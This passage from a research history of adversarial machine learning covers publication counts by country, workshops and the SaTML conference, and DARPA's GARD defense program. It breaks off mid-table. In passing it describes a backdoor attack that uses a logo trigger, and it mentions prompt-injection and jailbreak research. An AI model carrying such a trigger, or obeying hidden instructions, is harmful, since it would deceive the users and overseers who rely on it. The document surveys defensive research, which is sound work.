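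### Why the Emerging Technology Observatory's total is larger

ETO lists 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organization, 27% of the total. It lists 6,064 (18%) with an author at a US organization and 3,848 (12%) with an author at an Indian one. Dividing each count by its percentage gives totals of 33,300, 33,700 and 32,100, which differ because the percentages are rounded. Among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, ETO lists 1,084 (32%) with an author at a Chinese organization. That implies about 3,400 articles in this group, roughly a tenth of 33,000, as expected.

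This total is about 2.4 times the size of Carlini's list, although it covers a shorter period. Part of the gap exists because Carlini's list and its continuation include only papers on arXiv. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the collection behind its figures combines five sources and holds more than 280 million scholarly works, including journal articles and conference papers that were never posted on arXiv. The gap also exists partly because ETO counts papers on all of adversarial machine learning, not only adversarial examples.

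The rest probably comes from how ETO assigns articles to subjects. For its academic fields, a model compares each article's text with Wikipedia articles about a subject and scores its relevance. Each article counts toward its three highest-scoring subjects, which ETO calls a liberal standard that tends to raise the totals. If ETO tags adversarial machine learning in a similar way, it may include papers that use similar vocabulary but cover a different topic, such as those on generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other to produce realistic images and usually involve no attacker.

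People also disagree about which papers belong to a subject. When ETO built a classifier for AI safety, a neighboring subject, two people labeled each of 256 articles, and their labels matched for 75% of them. A model trained on labels like these can't settle borderline cases any better than the people who assigned the labels.

However, ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because it has lost access to much of the Chinese-language literature. The true worldwide total for adversarial machine learning, as ETO defines it, is therefore higher than 33,000, and the Chinese share is probably higher than 27%.

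### Where the authors work

| Country | Articles, 2019 to 2024 | Share of total | Change in yearly output | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | +105% | 25.9 |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | +395% | 11.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | +23% | 35.0 |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | +89% | 39.8 |
| Germany | 905 | 3% | −13% | 30.6 |
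| Singapore | 641 | 2% | +119% | 44.9 |

The table gives ETO's figures for seven of the ten most productive countries. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each.

The six-year totals don't show how quickly the order of countries changed. Annual output can be estimated from the totals and growth rates by assuming that each country's output changed in a straight line between 2019 and 2024. On that assumption, the United States published about 1,060 articles in 2019, China about 980, and India about 220. In 2024, China published about 2,010, India about 1,070, and the United States about 960. Real output surely did not follow a straight line, but assuming a constant percentage change gives the same order.

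Some of the fall in US output may be due to missing articles. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be incomplete because new articles take time to reach its sources. Any gaps in the 2024 data would lower every country's growth figure, so the true US change could be close to zero or slightly positive. Filling those gaps would also raise China's figure, so the difference between the two countries would remain.

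China's output and world share also grew rapidly in AI as a whole, according to *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023), which counted AI publications from 2013 to 2022. US output grew steadily, while its share slowly fell. If the decline in US papers on adversarial machine learning is real, it looks more like American researchers moving to other AI topics than a general decline in US AI research.

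Countries rank differently by citations. Articles with a US author average 43.3 citations and those with a Chinese author 25.9, but this comparison favors countries whose articles are older on average and have had more time to collect citations. Each country's share of the most-cited tenth of articles from each year is a fairer measure. US authors appear on 26% of those articles, compared with 18% of all articles. Chinese authors appear on 32%, also above their overall share. Indian authors appear on only 5%, compared with 12% of all articles.

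Nine of the ten most productive organizations are in China, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545 articles and Tsinghua University with 384. The tenth is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The ten most productive companies together account for at most 836 articles, about 2.5% of the total. Microsoft has the most, with 140, followed by Tencent with 128, Alibaba with 125 and IBM with 120. But company researchers wrote several of the field's widely cited papers, including the two that introduced adversarial examples to deep learning.

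### Growth compared with the rest of AI

A field's rising paper count is hard to interpret if the research around it is growing too. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of all English-language AI research from 2019 to 2024. This implies a total of about two million AI articles, about 1 in 60 of which would be on adversarial machine learning. The filter used for *AutoAdvExBench* also selected about 1 in 60 of its arXiv papers. The collections and definitions differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but both methods suggest that the topic is a small part of machine learning.

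Growth is harder to compare. On the same straight-line assumption as before, the combined yearly output of the ten most productive countries rose by a little under 70% between 2019 and 2024. Over the same years, ETO reports increases of 165% for research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, 213% for AI in medicine and 886% for large language models. The closest match is cybersecurity, which grew 57% between 2017 and 2022 according to ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research*. Since 2019, adversarial machine learning has grown at about the pace of cybersecurity and much more slowly than the parts of AI that ETO highlights, so its share of AI research has probably fallen.

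The evidence about share is weaker for arXiv. The 1 in 60 figure is an average over ten years, so it can't show a trend. Waseda's flat monthly counts would mean a falling share if total machine-learning postings kept rising over the same months, which seems likely given the growth in language-model research.

The field seems to have grown unusually fast from roughly 2016 to 2020, when the number of new papers rose from a handful a month to about 90. Most of that growth came before the countries and institutions that now produce the most papers took the lead.

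### The move to language models, agents and robots

The papers' topics have also changed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that adversarial machine learning research had shifted toward large, general-purpose language models. The 2026 titles on Waseda University's list support this. Papers on image classifiers, malware detectors and network-intrusion detectors still appear every month, but the list also includes many papers on chatbots that users talk into ignoring their safety rules, software agents that read untrusted web pages or documents, and robots controlled by models that combine vision and language.

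Most of these papers study attacks other than tiny changes to an image. The input might be an ordinary-looking sentence, and the failure might be a harmful answer or an unwanted action instead of a wrong label. An ℓ∞ bound has no meaning for a paragraph of text. The word "adversarial" now covers problems that involve an attacker and a learning system but often use little of the mathematics developed for images.

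The classifier's scores reflect this change and make the recent totals less certain. Of the 40 papers from August 2026 that score 90% or more, only about five concern language models or agents built on them, and another four concern models that combine images and language. Of the 34 that score from 40% to 45%, roughly half concern language models or agents. The classifier learned from Carlini's list, which contains mostly older work on other kinds of model, so it gives newer topics lower scores. A cut-off of 50% would remove many papers on these topics, and a cut-off of 30% would probably add many more. The flat rate of about 240 a month may therefore describe the older topic fairly well but miss growth in the newer one.

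Waseda University also keeps a separate list of papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars, drones and robots. The list goes back to 2013 and groups the papers by type of machine.

Older topics may be losing researchers to newer ones. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that work with tables of data, such as network-traffic records. It suggests that interest in large general-purpose models may have contributed to a relative decline in work on tables, but it doesn't test this explanation. It also found 53 publications spread over 46 venues, so researchers on that topic had almost no journal or conference in common.

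## From workshops to a dedicated conference

Researchers who attack and defend learning systems had a yearly workshop by about 2008, before anyone had reported adversarial examples in deep networks. They did not have a conference until February 2023, when the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) met, a little over nine years after Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on those examples. Its program also covers privacy, fairness and interpretability.

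### AISec and the meetings before 2013

The 2007 NIPS workshop and the Dagstuhl seminar that Biggio and Roli cited were single events, but the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) meets every year alongside the main security conference of the ACM, a professional body for computing. ACM numbered the 2024 meeting the 17th, and ACM (2025) numbered the meeting in Taipei on October 17, 2025, the 18th. If the earlier meetings were also annual, the first was in 2008.

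AISec covers attacks on learning systems as well as the use of machine learning for security. Its 2025 call for papers lists "adversarial learning" first among the theoretical topics, which also include differential privacy and the economics of security, and invites work that uses machine learning to detect spam, botnets and malware.

The AISec workshop accepted 24 papers in 2025. Judging by their titles, about ten concern language models, and five of those deal with prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) or jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety rules). Only one is clearly an adversarial-example paper of the older kind, an attack on speech recognition for maritime radio. Most of the rest are about privacy, making models forget training data, or detecting fraud and phishing. AISec has lasted for 18 editions partly by changing its subject, so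 its age is good evidence of a lasting community but weaker evidence of steady work on any one problem.

Some early researchers are still involved too. Pavel Laskov, who wrote the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines with Biggio and Nelson, was one of AISec's top reviewers in 2025, and several other reviewers came from Biggio's university, Cagliari.

### Workshops after 2014

The large machine-learning conferences began hosting events on adversarial robustness after 2014, starting with events such as the attack and defense competitions at NeurIPS. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) hosted a workshop on security and safety in machine-learning systems in 2021, where Croce and colleagues presented RobustBench. In 2023 it hosted BANDS, a workshop on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. The papers in BANDS's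 *Accepted Papers* (2023) include attacks on text models and image generators. The theme had widened further by 2025. ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (2025) lists posters on backdoors, discrimination testing and how to interpret language models.

The workshop on safe AI at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, held its seventh edition in 2025, so it began around 2019 if it met every year. CVF's *7th Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (2025) includes a paper on adversarial patches, printed patterns that make an object detector fail, and another on errors in human labeling. The workshop therefore covers adversarial examples, but most of its program could concern other kinds of failure.

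Engineers in narrower specialties set up their own workshops. The wireless security workshop described by ACM (2023) grew out of findings that adversarial attacks also work on models that process radio signals. ARTMAN, a workshop on resilient and trustworthy machine learning, had 10 papers in four sessions at its second edition in Hawaii, according to GRIFIN's *ARTMAN'24 program online* (2024). The 2024 workshop met before ACSAC, a security conference, and *ARTMAN '25* (2025) lists the third edition at the ACM conference that also hosts AISec. Software testers held the first edition of their workshop in Naples on April 1, 2025, according to ICST's *1st International Workshop on Secure, Accountable, and Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

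New workshops keep appearing. Cazzaro (2026) invited papers for the first *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems*, in Rome in September 2026. Cazzaro had published at the first SaTML and reviewed for AISec, so the new workshop comes from people who already had places to meet. The workshops planned for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the main security conferences, include one on secure AI agents. IEEE reports that the number of workshops at S&P and their attendance have grown steadily.

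Workshops can follow new topics this closely because they are quick to run. DSML's *Dependable and Secure Machine Learning* (2025) set its submission deadline for April 7, eleven weeks before the meeting on June 23. At the first SaTML, the gap was more than five months. DSML authors could publish a paper of up to six pages in the proceedings, or only a short abstract there and the full paper on arXiv.

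The number of workshops is hard to use as a measure of growth. Most of these meetings list adversarial attacks as one topic among several, so counting them all would overstate the activity on adversarial robustness. Workshops held for the first time in 2025 and 2026 show that organizers still expect enough people to attend, and suggest that no existing workshop had become the obvious venue.

### How SaTML began

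On May 20, 2022, Papernot (2022) sent a machine-learning mailing list a call for papers titled *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (SaTML). Four days later, the IEEE's Technical Community on Security and Privacy (TCSP), which oversees the organization's security conferences, held its yearly meeting. *2022 TCSP Business Meeting* (IEEE TCSP, 2022) lists SaTML as a newly sponsored conference with McDaniel and Papernot as program chairs.

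Deep Learning Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023) says that Papernot co-created the conference and earned his doctorate under McDaniel. The two had also proposed defensive distillation together, a defense that other researchers broke within months.

The call lists three aims: to understand the weaknesses inherent in machine-learning systems, to study how robust those systems are, and to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community". Two years later, Papernot said that the community "we started putting together at workshops" and at machine-learning and security conferences now had its own home. Wyllie (2024) reported the remark in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*. She was an undergraduate advised by Papernot and was writing for an institute that co-sponsored the event, so her account is friendly, but it is consistent with the call. Neither the call nor the remark contains a complaint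 that general conferences were turning this work away. Papernot wanted to bring together people who were already publishing in different places.

The review rules in the call that IEEE circulated borrowed from both machine-learning and security conferences. Authors submitted through OpenReview, a website that machine-learning conferences commonly use. As at security conferences, they could submit "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organize or challenge what an area already believes, and a paper could receive a major revision decision, under which the same reviewers judge a corrected version. Authors could tell vendors about a vulnerability while their paper was under review. If another conference had rejected the paper, they had to attach its reviews and explain what they had changed. The organizers evidently expected a good number of submissions that had been rejected elsewhere.

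### Four editions

dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* records the places and dates of the first three editions, and IEEE announced the fourth.

| Edition | Place and dates | Submissions | Accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Raleigh, February 8–10, 2023 | 152 | 40 | 140 |
| Second | Toronto, April 9–11, 2024 | 158 | 34 | 163 or 200 |
| Third | Copenhagen, April 9–11, 2025 | – | About 47 to 58 (estimate) | – |
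| Fourth | Munich, March 23–25, 2026 | – | Up to 123 | – |

The figures for Raleigh come from IEEE TCSP's *2023 TCSP Business Meeting* (2023). The committee has published two attendance figures for Toronto, 200 in *2024 TCSP Business Meeting* (2024) and 163 in *2025 TCSP Business Meeting* (2025). Attendance grew by 43% on the first figure and by 16% on the second. The second is probably more accurate, because the committee reported the round 200 less than six weeks after the conference, and it also lowered its count for a hardware-security conference from 215 to 210 between the two reports.

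Submissions to SaTML rose by 4% between its first two editions, while submissions to IEEE S&P rose by 28% over the same period, from 1,147 to 1,463. SaTML's acceptance rate fell from 26% to 22%, still higher than the 17% to 18% at S&P in those years.

IEEE (2025) published the Copenhagen proceedings in two volumes with 1,026 pages. Papers averaged about 18 pages in the 2023 proceedings and about 22 in 2024. At those lengths, the Copenhagen proceedings would hold roughly 47 to 58 papers, which would be the first clear growth in the number of papers.

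The Munich edition looks much larger. SaTML's *Program* (2026) lists posters for all accepted submissions, numbered 1 to 123. If all of these were papers, the conference accepted 3.6 times as many as in 2024, and at its earlier acceptance rates it would have received about 470 to 570 submissions. However, the organizers scheduled 21 paper talks on the first day, which at the same pace would give about 63 over three days. Either about half of the accepted submissions got a poster and no talk, or the numbering covers other things as well.

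### How much of SaTML concerns adversarial robustness

SaTML's organizers group papers into sessions, which gives a first estimate of how the program divides. The counts below come from the tables of contents in IEEE (2023) and IEEE (2024), with some sessions merged.

| Sessions | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defenses on finished models | 9 | 3 |
| Verification and certification | 5 | 3 |
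| Attacks during training | 3 | 6 |
| Privacy and collaborative learning | 9 | 11 |
| Fairness, interpretability, auditing and other | 14 | 11 |
| Total | 40 | 34 |

Session names are only a rough guide to what the papers cover. In 2023, the nine papers on finished models include one on generating alternative versions of a sentence and one on better-calibrated labels. The five on verification include one on corrupted training data and one on changes in the data that no attacker causes. Without these four, 10 of the 40 papers deal with adversarial robustness in the sense that began with Szegedy and colleagues. In 2024, 5 of 34 papers do, all three on finished models and two on certification.

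The share was therefore about 25% in the first year and 15% in the second. The drop of five papers could easily be chance, and other readers would classify a few titles differently, so these two programs support no estimate more precise than about a fifth.

The share of the program is steadier if papers on attacks on training are counted with those on adversarial robustness. Together they made up 14 papers in 2023 and 11 in 2024, about a third each year. Attacks on training fall outside adversarial robustness but within adversarial machine learning. In her report on Toronto, Wyllie describes a standard one, a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a small Hello Kitty logo to some training images and changes their labels. The finished model behaves normally until someone shows it an image with the logo, and then it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Some of the privacy papers also describe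 attacks, so adversarial machine learning as a whole made up more than a third.

The first day in Munich gives a similar result, although one day of three is a poor sample when the organizers group talks by theme. Four of its 21 papers fit the narrow definition. One reduces the extra data that adversarial training needs, one speeds up verification, and two attack models that read tables of data or look for fraud in Ethereum transactions. Another four study attacks in newer settings, including hidden instructions in the text that a language model reads, false documents planted where a chatbot will look them up, and attempts to remove or forge the marks that identify a model or its images. Including these brings the total to eight. Robustness research now makes up a fifth of the conference or more than a third, depending mostly on whether attacks through the text a chatbot reads are counted.

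The 2026 conference in Munich also combined security and privacy research. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) lists two program chairs: Konrad Rieck, who leads a group on machine learning and security, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, whose paper at the first SaTML was about buying data from people who care about privacy. The opening keynote was on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a system's output reveals little about any one person.

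### Whether a separate venue shows maturity

SaTML publishes a very small part of the work on adversarial examples. Its first two editions included about 15 papers on adversarial robustness in total, while Carlini's list was growing by roughly 2,000 papers a year. Many papers on such lists appear only as preprints, but larger conferences still publish far more of the peer-reviewed work than SaTML does. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers for 2026. If 1 in 60 concerned adversarial machine learning, the same proportion as in AI research overall, that would be about 90 papers.

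Security conferences have also made more room for the subject since SaTML began. Submissions to the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) rose from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025 (NDSS, 2025), and its organizers accepted 211 of the 2025 submissions (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025, *NDSS'25 Statistics*). The most common topic among the submissions was the security of machine learning, AI and language models. NDSS suspects that much of the overall rise came from the symposium's promotion in Chinese conference rankings, so the total is a poor measure of interest in machine learning. The promotion less easily explains why machine learning security was the most common topic. USENIX, which runs another leading security conference, asks authors to choose a primary topic and offers "Security of ML" as one of the choices. It gives a paper on prompt injection as an example, and puts papers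 that merely use machine learning to find software bugs under a different heading.

There is little sign that SaTML is drawing its subject away from the general conferences. If it were, these categories should be shrinking and the subject's leading figures would be leaving. Those figures have stayed. Papernot became a program chair of S&P for 2026, and Carmela Troncoso, who co-chaired SaTML in 2024, sits on the S&P steering committee. David Wagner, who worked with Carlini to break defensive distillation, co-wrote papers on defending against prompt injection for AISec in October 2025 and for SaTML five months later.

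The case that SaTML is mature is better, though not conclusive. In 2024, its second edition had 163 attendees (the lower of two reported figures), 158 submissions and 34 accepted papers. That year the Computer Security Foundations Symposium, a specialist meeting that dates from 1988, had 165 attendees, 205 submissions and 45 accepted papers. SaTML therefore reached a similar size quickly. It has also changed its program chairs and met in four countries, and by 2026 neither founder was in charge of the program, so it probably does not depend on its founders' enthusiasm.

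A dedicated conference doesn't prove that a field already exists, because organizers also use conferences to create one. Muehlhauser listed conferences among the standard tools for doing so, and Papernot wrote in his call that SaTML should help a community develop. The decision to hold the first edition therefore shows what two well-connected researchers and an IEEE committee wanted. The later editions are better evidence of a field, because authors and attendees had to choose to come back.

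Even so, the numbers are modest by the standards of the surrounding field. According to ICLR, informal evening-style meet-ups on machine-learning safety, which includes adversarial robustness, drew 150 to 300 people at general conferences in 2023 and 2024, as many as attended all of SaTML. Not everybody treated SaTML as a standard venue, either. ELLIS's *LLM Safety and Security Workshop* (2025), held in Copenhagen late that year, invited posters on work already accepted at any of 21 conferences and journals. The list included three robotics conferences but not SaTML, which had met in the same city that April.

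The first SaTML, in February 2023, is a late sign that research on adversarial robustness had become organized. DARPA had announced GARD four years earlier, and RobustBench had been public for more than two years, so researchers had already begun to share funding and measures of progress.

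## The DARPA program on deception attacks, 2019 to 2024

In early 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, asked for proposals for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program on defending machine-learning systems against attack. DARPA uses "deception attack" for any manipulation of a system's inputs that makes it behave incorrectly, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

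### From first notice to first award

Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) reported the first notice in January. On February 6, DARPA briefed interested bidders and announced the program in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The full solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed on February 12. Bidders had two weeks to send an abstract and until April 11 to send a full proposal. These short deadlines suggest DARPA expected to find research groups with ideas ready. DARPA told bidders to plan for a December 1 start, and the University of Maryland's award began on December 12, about eleven months after the first notice.

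Some later accounts date the program to 2022. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) says DARPA announced it in January 2022, and The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* calls it recently unveiled while quoting a DARPA official's 2024 remarks. The mistake probably began on December 21, 2021, when DARPA published software from the program. Four weeks later, Hunter's *DARPA Releases GARD Program to Help Strengthen AI Against Attacks* (2022), a post on a computing researchers' blog, treated that publication as the launch of a new program. The wrong date matters for a history of the field because it puts GARD only four months before the SaTML call for papers instead of more than three years before.

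### A young and pessimistic field

In 2019, DARPA wrote that attacks were getting stronger while requiring less knowledge of the target, and that each new defense prompted an attack that got around it. "The field now appears increasingly pessimistic," it said, because researchers suspected that effective defenses might be much harder to design than new attacks. It added that recent theoretical work suggested attacks on deep networks might be inevitable.

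DARPA offered no survey or other evidence of the mood, and an agency starting a program has reason to call the problem urgent. But the events of the previous few years support that description. Researchers had broken defensive distillation within months, and they had broken many later defenses in the same way.

Adversarial training was the only defense DARPA described as promising. DARPA said it worked against any attack that stays within the permitted changes, but that training was slow and the protection covered only changes measured in the way the trainer had chosen beforehand. For example, a network trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a street sign, which changes a few pixels a lot.

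DARPA also complained that nobody had a general theory of why models are vulnerable, and that the usual tests relied on simple measures with little relevance to security. It wanted defenses against whole categories of attack and refused to fund research aimed only at stopping specific ones. The program manager, Hava Siegelmann, suggested the immune system as a model, since it remembers an attack and responds better the next time. The solicitation encouraged ideas from biology but warned that resemblance to biology is not evidence of robustness.

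DARPA's diagnosis was less reliable about earlier research. It described blind attacks, in which the attacker can neither inspect nor query the target, as "rarely considered to date". More than five years earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had measured how often images altered to fool one network also fooled another, and Mądry and colleagues had tested their defense against blind attacks in 2017.

### Three phases and three kinds of work

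GARD was to last 48 months, with a first phase of 12 months and two more of 18 months each. DARPA divided the work into theory, defenses and a testbed. The theory teams would look for the causes of vulnerability and for limits on what any defense can achieve. The defense teams, whose work DARPA called the heart of the program, would build algorithms and submit them for testing. One testbed team would write the testing software, keep a library of published attacks, and implement the older defenses that served as a baseline. To keep teams from evaluating their own work, DARPA did not allow an organization with a theory or defense contract to also hold the testbed contract.

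Every defense team had to work on still images and on sound, video or both. The tests were to become harder in each phase:

| Phase | Inputs | Tasks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | One camera or microphone | Classify, detect and locate objects; identify speakers | Published attacks on finished models or on training data |
| 2 (18 months) | Several cameras or microphones | Also predict | Black-box attacks, combined attacks and backdoors |
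| 3 (18 months) | Mixed sensors, such as sound with video | Also adapt during use | White-box attacks with more resources |

DARPA asked for at least one physical-world test per phase and for image collections at least as large as ImageNet, because it thought much of the earlier work used data too simple to be informative. The theory teams also had to publish, and in the second phase alone DARPA expected at least two papers from them with generally useful results. The program therefore added directly to the paper counts people often use to measure the field.

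DARPA planned to leave white-box attacks until the end, whereas academic researchers normally start with them. The testbed team seems to have abandoned that plan early. Its test descriptions from June 2020, about six months into the program, already include white-box and adaptive attacks.

Some of the exclusions kept GARD close to adversarial robustness in the narrow sense. DARPA left out stolen data and privacy, game theory, and ordinary cybersecurity. It also left out resistance to random noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce an input that noise would almost never produce. Methods that only detect attacks were excluded as well. Because GARD was basic research, DARPA also ruled out attacks on military systems and the use of military data.

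The exclusion of new attacks was the most open to objection. DARPA wanted to develop and test defenses only against published attacks, and it told the research teams not to invent new ones for their work. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to a scenario, but an adaptive attack on a new defense can't already be in the literature. Under a strict reading of the rule, a defense could have passed because the available attacks were the wrong ones, as defensive distillation first did. The adaptive attacks in the 2020 test descriptions suggest that the evaluators didn't read the rule strictly.

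### Two measures of a defense

DARPA scored defenses by how much lost accuracy they recovered. Let N be the model's accuracy with no attack and no defense, P its accuracy under attack without a defense, B its accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defense. The two main measures were the Defense Figure of Merit and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense:

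DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores. It is 0 if the defense does nothing and 1 if the defended model does as well under attack as the original model did without one. DIBD compares the accuracy the new defense restores with the accuracy the baseline restores, so any value above 1 is an improvement. DARPA named the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as a possible baseline.

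The targets rose steeply. Each cell below gives the DFOM target and then the DIBD target.

| Phase | Images | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.3 and 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.7 and 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 and 3 | 0.95 and 100 | 0.95 and 100 |

Public figures for CIFAR-10, taken from the RobustBench ranking, illustrate the formulas, though they are not GARD results. An ordinary model has an accuracy of N = 94.78% on clean pictures and P = 0% under attack. An early adversarially trained model, which serves here as the baseline, keeps B = 44.04%, and a much newer one keeps M = 73.71%. Then

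DFOM = 73.71 / 94.78 ≈ 0.78

DIBD = 73.71 / 44.04 ≈ 1.67.

The newer model would meet the second-phase target on the first measure but miss it on the second. It would need 88.08% accuracy under attack to reach a DIBD of 2, and 132%, which is impossible, to reach 3.

The reason is that the two measures are not independent. The baseline has its own DFOM, here 44.04 / 94.78, or about 0.46, and dividing the new defense's DFOM by the baseline's gives the DIBD. A perfect defense, with M equal to N, therefore has a DIBD of

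(N − P) / (B − P) = 94.78 / 44.04 ≈ 2.15.

With these numbers, a defense could exceed that figure only by making the model more accurate under attack than the original was on clean images. The final image target of 3 was achievable only if the baseline restored less than a third of the lost accuracy. For sound and video, a DIBD of 100 required a baseline that restored less than 1%. DARPA apparently expected existing defenses to be nearly useless on those inputs, and in 2019 there was little work on them to suggest otherwise.

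The DFOM target of 0.95 was hard to meet because a defended model can hardly do better under attack than on clean inputs, so any clean accuracy that the defense gives up also limits its score. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. Even if no attack had ever fooled the network, its DFOM would have been at most 87.3 / 95.2, or about 0.92.

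DFOM and DIBD also come out too high if the attack is weak against the new defense. DARPA warned that a tester could game a third figure, N − M, with a weak attack and a weak defense, but it gave no such warning about the other two.

DARPA wanted teams to calculate the measures on many random samples and report the spread, with the targets "in the 90th percentile" of the results. That could mean that 90% of the samples had to meet the target, or only the best 10%. Meeting a target was not meant to be enough, because DARPA also planned to consider computing time, energy use and the attacker's level of access. It gave the example of a defense that meets its goal but needs too much computation to be practical.

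### Who received the money

Intel announced on April 9, 2020, that it would lead one team as prime contractor, with the Georgia Institute of Technology as its partner. Intel called it a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort and gave no exact sum. The first phase of its work concerned object detectors, which find and label several things in one scene. The team planned to check whether detections were coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, a bus that appears in one frame of a video but not in the frames around it would be suspicious. Intel said it was taking part to improve security across the industry and to serve its own customers' interests.

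DARPA's cooperative agreement with the University of Maryland began with $186,000 and a base period of twelve months, according to federal award data reproduced in HigherGov's *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020007*. By the time the agreement ended on May 15, 2024, DARPA had committed $3,077,884, or about $700,000 for each year of work. The total grew mostly because DARPA added money as it extended the agreement, so the growth is only weak evidence of the quality of the results, although DARPA could have stopped the funding.

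DARPA awarded the testbed contract, HR001120C0114, to Two Six Technologies of Arlington, Virginia. IBM, the University of Chicago, Google Research and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, also worked on the shared tools. MITRE produced datasets and test scenarios. It was probably the program's evaluator, because DARPA had reserved scenario design for an evaluator that it would appoint outside the solicitation.

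According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the agency planned to spend $6.1 million on GARD in fiscal 2019, which ended that September, and requested $17.244 million for fiscal 2020, when the contracts would begin. The fiscal 2020 request was about 8% of the request for mathematics and computer science within DARPA's basic research. It was close to the $16.8 million for Machine Common Sense, a new program on giving AI everyday knowledge, and the $14.5 million for a program on training models with less labeled data, so GARD was an ordinary-sized program for DARPA. One sentence in the GARD entry calls the program "RAIAD", probably an earlier name left in by mistake.

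According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the program was ending. If each of the three years in between fell between $10 million and $17.2 million, the whole program cost between $63 million and $85 million. This estimate is rough because requests differ from spending and the program could easily have peaked in its middle years. DARPA said it had invested more than $2 billion in its wider AI campaign since 2018, so GARD accounted for perhaps 3% or 4% of that total.

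### The released tools

In December 2021, two years into the contracts, DARPA (2021) publicly released the program's main tools. Bruce Draper, who had taken over as program manager, compared the decision with cryptography, where openness to outside attack had improved the technology. He wanted GARD to "create a community" for exchanging ideas and tools, so by then the program explicitly aimed to build a field as well as defenses.

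The program's central tool is a testbed called Armory. A researcher writes a configuration file that names a model, a dataset, an attack and a defense, and Armory runs the test in a standard software environment so that others can repeat it or swap in a different attack. Armory takes its attacks and defenses from a software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). ART began outside GARD, and the program added datasets and evaluation methods to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) gives the program too much credit when it lists the toolbox among the things that "resulted" from GARD.

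The third release, APRICOT, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural settings. Each patch is a pattern designed to make an object detector report something that isn't there. The photographs test attacks that work in the physical world, but the patches are fixed, so nobody can redesign them to defeat a particular defense. A later version, DAPRICOT, replaces the printed patches with small green screens and records the lighting. A tester can then design a patch against the defense under test and insert it digitally, as if somebody had printed it.

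Google Research supplied a set of deliberately broken defenses, each representing a common idea, so that researchers could learn to evaluate defenses by finding the faults. DARPA explained that researchers often believe a defense works against many attacks, then find that a slight variation defeats it. GARD thus funded training in attack methods, although it had discouraged its own teams from inventing attacks.

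Outside use of Armory seems to have been modest. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, from a site that indexes open-source software, lists 183 users who had bookmarked the project, 66 copies made by other developers and 227 downloads in one month. Twenty-seven people contributed code, and two of them made almost half of the 2,030 recorded changes. These figures cover only the original Armory, which the developers later reserved for GARD's own teams, directing everyone else to a rewritten package. ART had its own users, and DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, recommended the whole set of tools.

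### Published results

DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists these tools but gives no scores. The solicitation required the testbed team to deliver its test results to DARPA, so the agency presumably knows how well the defenses worked. The closest thing to a published evaluation is Armory's *Scenarios*, which describes the tests and gives accuracies for undefended models and simple baseline defenses, but no DFOM or DIBD for any GARD team.

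The scenarios followed the plan fairly closely. In the first ones, from June 2020, a model classifies satellite photographs or identifies speakers. Versions from December 2020 cover poisoned traffic-sign data and printed patches, and those from July 2021 add video, speech recognition, and a task that combines radar with optical satellite images. The January 2022 versions add simulated street scenes with color and depth. In the satellite scenario, a person may glance at the images, so an attack must avoid attracting attention. The evaluators set no numerical limit on small changes and told testers to use their own judgment, which is more realistic than an ℓ∞ bound but makes results harder to compare.

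The baseline figures can be used to check the program's targets. The last column below gives the DIBD a perfect defense would have, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test | N | P | B | DIBD of a perfect defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
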